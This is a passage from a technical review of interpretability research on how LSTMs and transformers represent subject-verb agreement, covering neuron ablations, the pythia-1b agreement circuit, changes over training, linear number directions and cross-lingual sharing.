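This procedure finds a different kind of unit than an activation swap does. By the end of a sentence the model has usually already processed the verb, so a selected unit may respond to an agreement error without having contributed to predicting the verb. Discarding the sign of the activation also hides some number units. A unit like the Italian LSTM's 815, whose sign marks the subject's number, could have the same magnitude whether or not the verb matched.

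The selected units were at least consistent. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected units separately on two halves of the sentences for a phenomenon, the two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their members. Random sets would share 1%. The overlap was also 1% when they selected units after randomly labelling grammatical sentences "grammatical" or "ungrammatical".

Different kinds of agreement also shared units. BLiMP tests agreement between subjects and verbs, between determiners and nouns (*these books*), and between pronouns such as *herself* and the words they refer to. On average, subject-verb phenomena shared 40% of their units with each other, determiner-noun phenomena 69% and pronoun phenomena 23%. The overlap between different kinds of agreement was 15% to 23%, compared with 6% to 8% between agreement and other grammatical phenomena. No unit in any model was among the top 1% for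 all 67 phenomena, which is evidence against a general-purpose set of syntax units.

The researchers conclude that agreement forms a meaningful category inside the models, but one of their controls makes this less clear. They also selected units that responded when they replaced a noun or verb with another word, which changed the meaning but left the grammar intact. These units shared 13.3% of their members with the agreement units, only slightly less than the lowest overlap between kinds of agreement, 15.3%. The overlap for subject-verb agreement is well above the control, so the conclusion is safer there than for pronouns.

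In Gemma, the units for agreement in Russian and English overlapped by 10%, and those for Chinese and English by 2%. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax shared more subject-verb agreement units. This fits Mueller and colleagues' results for XGLM, in which languages shared some agreement neurons but not most of them.

Overlap does not show that the shared units have the same function in each kind of agreement. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that testing this would require further interventions. One such intervention would be to ablate the units that respond to errors like *these book* and measure the effect on agreement in *the boy near the cars greets*.

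### Why the comparison with random units matters

Kryvosheieva and colleagues ablated the units for each phenomenon and tested the models on that phenomenon with sentences they had not used to select the units. Setting the top 1% of units to zero lowered accuracy by an average of 7.61 percentage points across the 67 phenomena and seven models, compared with 1.68 points for a random 1%. In an appendix, they repeated the test with smaller and larger sets.

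| Units removed | Loss with selected units | Loss with random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |

A claim of localisation should rest on how much more damage comes from removing the selected units than from removing the same number of random ones, because removing thousands of random units can also do serious damage. When 0.5% of units were removed, removing the selected ones did more than five times as much damage as removing random ones. At 5%, it did only 1.2 times as much, so removing random units would have done about 84% of the damage.

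One interpretation is that the important units are all in the top 1%, which would support localisation. The next 4% would then be little better than a random choice, and removing them too would cause mainly general damage. The other interpretation is that removing 5% of units causes so much general damage that it hides any specific contribution, in which case the result would be little evidence of where the function is. Going from 1% to 5% added 7.6 points to the loss with selected units and 11.0 points with random ones, which fits both interpretations. Removing only the units ranked between 1% and 5%, and comparing the effect with that of removing a random 4%, would help to separate the two.

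The 5% result limits what one can conclude from a large ablation. The two number units of the English LSTM made up 0.15% of the network, and removing one of them lowered accuracy on SP sentences by 33 points. The losses in the newer study are averages over many phenomena, so they could hide equally large effects in particular conditions, just as average accuracy on natural text hid the effect of the LSTM's singular unit.

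The average also hides large differences between models. Removing the selected 1% lowered Gemma's score by 20.9 points and Mistral's by 12.7, but DeepSeek-LLM-7B's by only 0.8. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average loss is 3.9 points, about half the overall average.

Replacing units with an average value instead of zero also reduced the contrast, with losses of 7.88 points for selected units and 5.82 for random ones. The researchers gave every unit the same value, the mean over all units in all layers, which is not how mean ablation is usually done. In five of the seven models that mean was almost zero, and the losses closely matched those from zero ablation. The extra damage from ablating random units therefore probably came mainly from the other two models, GPT2-XL and Gemma.

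## Agreement circuits in transformers: neurons, attention heads and directions

Kryvosheieva and colleagues found units that respond to agreement but did not trace how the subject's number reaches them. Other researchers look for the whole circuit, meaning the components and connections that carry the number from the subject to the verb.

An LSTM must carry the number of *guard* through every later word of *the guard near the doctors*, while a transformer can leave it at the subject's position until an attention head copies it to predict the verb. The transformer therefore needs nothing like a closed input gate to protect the number from *doctors*, but the head must copy the number from *guard* rather than *doctors*.

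### From subject to verb in pythia-1b

Yao and colleagues gave the most detailed account of an agreement circuit in October 2026. They used 400 sentence pairs to find the circuit's components and another 192 to test them. The sentences in each pair differ only in the subject's number. The agreement gap is the average log ratio of the correct verb form's probability to the incorrect form's. In pythia-1b, this gap, written $G_b$, is 3.48 on the original sentences. On their partners it is −3.48, because the verb form that was correct in the original sentence stays in the numerator.

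Testing a single neuron takes one to two seconds, so testing all 131,072 at one position would take between 36 and 73 hours. Yao and colleagues instead ranked the neurons with a gradient method that takes about 40 seconds, which Jafari and colleagues introduced in *RelP* (2025). A neuron's score is its activation times the derivative of the gap with respect to that activation, averaged over the sentences:

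$$\text{score}(n) = \text{mean of } a_n\,\frac{\partial G_b}{\partial a_n}$$

Ordinary gradients are misleading where a function is flat, as in the earlier work on influence paths. Pythia's neurons apply a function that turns an input of −0.75 into an output of −0.17, but the curve is flat at that point, so no gradient passes through the neuron even though its output is not zero. *RelP* replaces the curve with a straight line through the origin and that point, with a slope of −0.17 / −0.75 = 0.23. The ranking only identifies candidate neurons, which the researchers then tested by ablation and activation swaps.

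Their final circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons are in layers 1 to 12 and act at the subject's position, where they respond to plural nouns. One in layer 5 has an average activation of 3.31 for plural nouns, −0.10 for singular ones and −0.11 for words that aren't nouns. The attention head, head 7 in layer 13 (L13 H7), moves the subject's number to the last word before the verb, where the other eight neurons respond to it in layers 14 and 15.

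These eight neurons include separate ones for singular and plural. One is active after plural subjects and makes *are* more likely, and another is active after singular subjects and makes *is* more likely. Units 988 and 776 in the English LSTM are split in a similar way. Five of the eight neurons favour the wrong verb form, and ablating all five increases the gap by 24.7%. It is unclear why training produces them.

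The table gives the necessity and sufficiency of the circuit and of some larger and smaller sets of components, in per cent.

| Components | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 18 neurons and L13 H7 | 78 | 83 |
| All neurons in the same layers and positions, and L13 H7 | 83 | 88 |
| L13 H7 alone | 67 | 68 |
| One direction in L13 H7 | 70.9 | 71.5 |
| The other 255 dimensions of L13 H7 | −4.5 | −3.3 |

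Ablating the circuit shrinks the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, a 78% reduction. Swapping it moves the gap to −2.29, which is 83% of the way to the partner's gap of −3.48. Ablating or swapping all 114,688 neurons in the same layers and positions raises either score by only five percentage points.

These scores are weak evidence about the ten neurons at the subject, because both tests set the output of L13 H7 directly, and changing the neurons that feed into it can't alter that output any further. Other tests provide the evidence for the subject neurons. Swapping or ablating about 31 neurons at the subject's position, without directly changing the head, is enough to score 50% on both measures. Yao and colleagues also swapped single neurons twice, the second time preventing the change from passing through a given head. By the end of training, most of the important neurons they tested affected the verb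 mainly through L13 H7.

The head's contribution fits into one dimension. At each position, its output consists of 256 numbers before the model projects it into the residual stream. Yao and colleagues trained a method called distributed alignment search to find a direction $v$ in this list along which a swap changes the verb. If $x$ is the head's output on one sentence and $x_s$ its output on the partner, the swapped output is

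$$x' = x + (x_s \cdot v - x \cdot v)\,v$$

Suppose the head's output had only two numbers, with $v$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $x$ = (2, 1), so $x \cdot v$ is 2. If $x_s \cdot v$ is −1, the swap subtracts 3 times $v$ and gives (0.2, −1.4). Both numbers change, but the output moves only along $v$. In pythia-1b, swapping the amount along $v$ has as much effect as swapping the whole head, and the other 255 dimensions slightly oppose agreement.

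A signal can therefore be one-dimensional and still be spread over all 256 values. Researchers who changed these values one at a time could find information about grammatical number in all of them and conclude that the coding is distributed.

### Where the circuit works and what it leaves out

Yao and colleagues found the circuit with prepositional phrases only, so they tested whether it also handles other sentences, including 80 from Wikipedia.

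| Type | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | the guard near the doctors | 78 | 83 |
| Subject relative clause | the guard that liked the doctor | 86 | 89 |
| Object relative clause | the guard that the doctor liked | 76 | 80 |
| Nothing between | the guard | 67 | 78 |
| Wikipedia | the origins of Imagism | 73 | 82 |

Sufficiency was also 82% with new subject nouns, 85% with new verbs, and 85% for sentences such as *at the office, the guard near the doctors*, in which the first noun is not the subject. These sentences help to test whether a model matches the verb to the subject or just to the first noun, a question the LSTM experiments left open. The opening phrases contain only singular nouns, so a model that matched the verb to the first noun would always prefer the singular verb. Its average gap over singular and plural subjects would be about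 zero, whereas the gap in pythia-1b was 4.33. The comma after the opening phrase might still help the model to find the subject.

An adverb before the verb, as in *the guard near the doctors often*, lowers the circuit's sufficiency to 42%. The full model handles these sentences well, with a gap of 3.70, so components outside the circuit must carry more of the number information. Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight neurons before the verb may work only directly after a noun phrase. The LSTM's plural unit, 776, is more general in this respect, since ablating it still lowered accuracy by 35.5 points on PS sentences with an adverb in the same place.

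The researchers also chose the circuit partly by hand. They collected 21 candidate neurons using two methods, then removed the three whose loss mattered least, and they don't claim that the result is the smallest or best circuit. Another head, L15 H2, carries some of the number information by itself, with scores of about 14%. L13 H7 takes information from the preposition as well as the subject. Swapping only what it takes from the subject's position gives a sufficiency of 38%, and swapping only what it takes from the preposition gives 18%. Some of the number information has therefore already moved from *guard* to *near* through heads outside the circuit.

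The circuit also excludes the first MLP layer, layer 0. Ablating that layer at the subject makes the correct verb much less probable, while ablating layer 5 there makes almost no difference. Yao and colleagues suspect that layer 0 builds the number signal from the noun and that their circuit only carries it.

The most important question for syntax is how the model selects the subject, and the circuit does not explain why L13 H7 takes the number of *guard* instead of *doctors*. The sentences in each pair have the same structure, so a component that marks the subject's position would behave the same way in both, and swapping it between them would have no effect. Gradient tracing can miss unit 1150 in the LSTM for the same reason. The pythia-1b circuit is a counterpart of the LSTM's two number units, but no one has yet identified a counterpart of unit 1150, which seems to control them.

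### Changes during training

To see how such circuits develop, Yao and colleagues examined pythia-1b and ten training runs of the smaller pythia-410m at several points in their 143,000 training steps. All of them had learned agreement by step 2,000. Between that step and the end of training, the smaller models' median accuracy on sentence pairs fell from 96.9% to 91.7%, and pythia-1b's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 94.8%.

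The circuits changed much more than these scores suggest. For each model, the researchers estimated the smallest number of top-ranked neurons at the subject's position that were together at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient. The table shows this number at four steps, along with the most important attention head early and late in training.

| Run | 2,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 | Head at 2,000 | Head at 143,000 |
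|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410m, run 0 | 766 | 15 | 14 | 12 | L22 H11 | L22 H11 |
| 410m, run 1 | 462 | 22 | 12 | 6 | L19 H15 | L19 H15 |
| 410m, run 2 | 345 | 29 | 23 | 48 | L23 H10 | L21 H9 |
| 410m, run 3 | 491 | 14 | 12 | 30 | L23 H11 | L23 H0 |
| 410m, run 4 | 446 | 160 | 35 | 255 | L17 H8 | L22 H6 |
| 410m, run 5 | 477 | 178 | 58 | 29 | L20 H15 | L20 H15 |
| 410m, run 6 | 569 | 15 | 9 | 8 | L21 H6 | L22 H4 |
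| 410m, run 7 | 473 | 17 | 16 | 14 | L17 H3 | L17 H3 |
| 410m, run 8 | 467 | 14 | 15 | 14 | L22 H7 | L16 H13 |
| 410m, run 9 | 472 | 24 | 36 | 58 | L23 H1 | L16 H14 |
| 1b | 555 | 21 | 41 | 31 | L15 H7 | L13 H7 |

Every run needed fewer neurons at the end than at step 2,000, and most needed far fewer. The counts are rough because the researchers tested only powers of two (such as 16, 32 and 64) and interpolated between them.

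Runs 3 and 4 are exceptions because their general prediction error jumped late in training, and their neuron counts rose at the same time. By the end, run 3 used none of the 12 neurons it had relied on at step 50,000, and run 4 used only one of its 35. Yao and colleagues single out these two runs, but the counts for runs 2 and 9 also more than doubled after step 18,000 or 50,000. Runs 2 and 9 kept most of their earlier neurons and ended with the weakest leading heads, which scored 34% and 32%, compared with 49% to 88% in the other eight runs. In runs 2 and 9, the subject's number may reach the verb through several heads.

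In pythia-1b, the heads changed during training while most of the subject neurons stayed. L15 H7 led at step 2,000 with a score of 49% but fell to 4% by the end, while L13 H7 rose to 67%. Of the 21 subject neurons at step 18,000, 18 were still in the final set. Layer 15 is the last layer, so later neurons can hardly strengthen the signal from a head there, whereas a head in layer 13 leaves two more layers in which they can. This might explain the shift, since neurons just before the verb became much more important during training. But the ten smaller models show no general trend. The leading head was replaced by one in an earlier layer in three models, in a later layer in two and in the same layer in one. It stayed the same in the other four.

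Even in a fully trained model, the circuit researchers find depends on how they look for it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports 75 agreement circuits from five models, found using nouns of different frequencies and different random samples of sentences. Circuits from different samples with equally frequent nouns differed about as much as circuits from nouns of different frequencies. Yet the circuits kept 90% to 94% of the models' accuracy on average, and never less than 80%. The search method and the difficulty of the sentences also affect a circuit's size. In *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, Africa (2025) found circuits containing between 12 and 125 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, using a simple search that can miss important combinations. Yao and colleagues' 18 neurons are therefore best understood as one compact description of the mechanism among several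 possible ones.

### Comparing 2 of 1,300 with 18 of 131,072

The two number units make up 0.15% of the English LSTM's units. The 18 neurons make up 0.014% of pythia-1b's MLP neurons, a share about 11 times smaller. The two studies counted different things, so the smaller share may not mean that agreement is even more localised in the transformer.

| | English LSTM | pythia-1b |
|---|---|---|
| Counted | Two number units | 18 MLP neurons |
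| Not counted | Ten short-range units, unit 1150 | L13 H7, other heads, first MLP layer |
| Where the ablation applies | At every word | At one position per neuron |
| Replacement value | Zero | Average activity |
| Effect | Removing one unit brings accuracy near chance for one subject number when there is an attractor | Removing the whole circuit shrinks the gap by 78%, averaged over all conditions |

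These shares depend on what we count. Including the ten short-range units and unit 1150 raises the LSTM's share to 13 of 1,300, or 1%. Including the first MLP layer raises the transformer's to 8,210 neurons, or 6.3%. Each neuron in the circuit acts at only one position, so we could also count every neuron separately at each of the five words in *the guard near the doctors*. The 18 are then 0.003% of the total. The transformer's share therefore varies by a factor of about 2,000.

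The effects are also hard to compare, because a drop in accuracy doesn't translate directly into a drop in the average agreement gap. A fair comparison would calculate necessity for units 776 and 988 together, using mean ablation and the agreement gap.

The comparison supports the weaker conclusion that a few components in each network can largely control the verb's number, although each network also has other routes for the same information.

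### Are neurons the right pieces?

Many researchers doubt that neurons are sensible units to count, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things and one concept may be spread over many neurons. They often use sparse autoencoders instead, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few features chosen from many thousands. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues applied this method to agreement. Yao and colleagues report that the resulting circuits for Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b contained fewer than 250 components. In a separate experiment, Marks, Rager and colleagues edited a classifier by removing features that people had judged irrelevant to its task, which worked much better than removing neurons.

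Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons had looked worse than features because researchers used the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of the neurons' activations. An MLP computes an activation for each neuron, then mixes the activations to produce its output. The nonlinear function acts separately on each activation but not on each output coordinate, so the activations are more likely to have meanings of their own.

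They tested this on agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, with two measures. Faithfulness is the share of the model's verb preference that remains when everything outside the circuit is set to its average value. Completeness is the share that remains when the circuit itself is set to its average value. A perfect circuit would score 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. About 200 neurons were enough to come close to both scores, as few as with autoencoder features. When the researchers ranked both with averaged gradients, circuits built from output coordinates had to be about 100 times larger than those built from activations.

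This result casts doubt on the apparent contrast between the LSTM and GPT-2. Finlayson and colleagues, and later Mueller and colleagues, treated each coordinate of a layer's output as a neuron, and Mueller's group needed nearly 4,500 of these to reproduce the effect of changing the subject in GPT-2 Medium. Some of the neurons may have been needed because of the choice of coordinates rather than how the model handles agreement. Repeating the swaps with MLP activations in the same model would show how much this choice matters.

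A circuit with few neurons can still be complicated. When Arora and colleagues also removed connections between neurons, their best method still needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Number as a direction

Another approach ignores individual neurons and looks for directions in a model's activity, like the one in L13 H7. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe to tell singular subjects from plural ones, removed the direction it used, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until they had up to eight directions. They then changed the model's vectors along these directions. If $\lambda_j$ is the amount of a vector $h$ along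 direction $b_j$, the changed vector is

$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha \sum_j \lambda_j b_j$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the number information along these directions. Setting $\alpha = 2$ flips each $\lambda_j$ to $-\lambda_j$, which should turn a singular vector into an equally strong plural one.

Before the intervention, BERT chose the right verb in 91.7% of sentences such as *the author that the teachers admire is happy*. Changing the vectors at all positions in layer 8 lowered this to 15.4%, so BERT mostly chose the wrong form. This intervention used $\alpha = 5$, which turns $\lambda_j$ into $-4\lambda_j$ and may produce stronger number signals than the model normally has. Hao and Linzen report the same pattern, with weaker effects, for smaller $\alpha$.

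The change did not make BERT worse at predicting words other than nouns and verbs, whereas changing eight random directions multiplied its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about 53. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the decoded information than a successful probe alone would be.

The intervention also showed where BERT encoded the subject's number. In sentences where only the subject indicates its number, changing the subject's vector in any layer from 0 to 6 reversed the number of nearly all the predicted verbs. In *the author that admires the teacher is happy*, the verb *admires* also shows that the subject is singular, and changing the subject's vector had no effect. Changing the vectors of both *author* and *admires* had no effect either, so BERT had spread the information over more positions. By layer 12, the number was encoded at the position of the masked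 verb, and changing it there lowered accuracy to 7.6%.

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for a similar direction in six larger or newer models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. The method starts from a score that is high when the model prefers *are* and *were* to *is* and *was*. A useful direction has to meet two conditions: the model's activity must vary along it, and the score must depend on it. Let $H$ contain the activity for each sentence, relative to the average, and $J$ the derivatives of the score with respect to that activity. The singular value decomposition

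$$HJ^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$$

then ranks directions by both conditions at once, with the largest values in $\Sigma$ marking the most important ones. Schiffman calls the resulting set of directions a core. For agreement, a single direction in the late layers stood out in all six models.

Schiffman measured agreement as an AUC calculated from the scores for plural and singular subjects, where guessing gives 0.5. Keeping only the core direction left the AUC at 0.91 or higher, and reversing it lowered the AUC to 0.10 or less. After *the key next to the cabinets*, the probability of *is* fell from 0.51 to 0.01 and that of *are* rose from 0.06 to 0.75. When Schiffman intervened throughout a longer text, GPT-2 Medium wrote that "all men is created equal".

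Removing the direction lowered the AUC to 0.25 or less, well below chance, so the remaining activity must have favoured the wrong verb. This could be due to the attractors in some of the sentences or to components that oppose agreement, like the five neurons in pythia-1b.

Schiffman argues that researchers should study what independently trained models share, because circuits may be accidents of one training run. The leading heads differ across the ten pythia-410m runs, which supports this premise. Schiffman also found that sentences' positions along the core direction correlated between models, at 0.92 to 0.97 among the three GPT-2 models and 0.62 to 0.94 between model families.

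Any two models that handle agreement well must separate singular from plural subjects before predicting the verb, so we should expect their values to correlate. Schiffman partly addresses this concern by showing that the correlations stay positive after accounting for the grammatical number of both nouns.

The single dimension might also follow from the method, because the score is a single number and late layers are close to the output. Schiffman replies that the later layers are nonlinear, so one direction would not necessarily be enough. He adds that the direction the output layer uses for the verbs fails the same tests. A simpler direction, the difference between average activity for plural and singular subjects, is nearly the same as the core.

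A core near the output shows that the model ends up representing grammatical number in a simple form, but not which noun the number came from or how the model chose that noun. Circuits show more of this, even if their details vary between models.

### Sharing between languages

If a model represents grammatical number as a direction, it could use the same direction for several languages. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, tested this in Gemma 2B with English and Spanish. The most important attention head in both languages was head 7 in layer 13. The main head in pythia-1b has the same label only by coincidence, since the two models were trained separately and head numbers are arbitrary.

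The first principal component of this head's output separates singular from plural subjects. Neuron 2069 in the same layer responds to this component. Its activation is positive for plural subjects, which favours verbs like *are*, and negative for singular subjects, which favours verbs like *is*. Unit 815 in the Italian LSTM uses the same two-way coding. Neuron 2069 can take large values of either sign because Gemma's MLPs multiply two quantities to get each activation.

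Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the direction from English sentences and added it to the head's output in Spanish ones. The model then preferred plural verbs after singular subjects, and subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. The most likely words other than verbs hardly changed. In the newer Gemma 2 2B, the same intervention reversed the model's preference after plural subjects but only weakened it after singular ones.

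The main head attends broadly to the earlier words, while another important head, L17 H4, attends mostly to the subject noun. As in BERT and pythia-1b, some of the number information seems to have spread from the subject to other words before the main head moves it. Gemma 2B also has a head that works against agreement, so opposing components are not unique to Pythia.

The shared direction seems to contradict Mueller and colleagues' finding that most agreement neurons in XGLM are specific to one language. The findings may differ because XGLM and Gemma do. But both could hold in one model if language-specific neurons detected the number of each noun and a shared direction then carried it to the verb. Applying both methods to the same model would test this.

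Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues extended the comparison to 29 languages and five model families in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (August 2026). They gave the models prompts such as "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: she", adapted to each language. To map the important heads for each language, they swapped the output of one attention head at a time between prompts with different pronouns.

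The maps of two languages whose verbs change with the subject were more similar than the maps of one such language and a language like Chinese, whose verbs don't change. English was in between, and its maps were closer to those of the inflecting languages when the prompt involved the third person singular, the only case in which an English present-tense verb normally changes. This suggests that the heads respond to the need for agreement, and that a model doesn't simply treat English as a separate type of language.

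The study gives less support for shared number circuits than its size suggests. The subject is a pronoun right before the verb, so the models never have to choose between two nouns. Only one of the four comparisons changes the subject's number. The other three change its person but not its number, as from *I* to *she*. Gidi and colleagues point out that they examined only attention heads, and that MLPs may be important in reading, transforming or amplifying the signal.

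They also report that heads important in two languages distribute their attention in almost the same way, with a similarity of about 0.93. But they divided attention into only three categories: the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else. "Everything else" received over two thirds of the attention on average, so heads could look similar even if they attended to different words within that category. Repeating the test with noun subjects and attractors would show whether the shared heads find the subject or only take information from the nearest pronoun.
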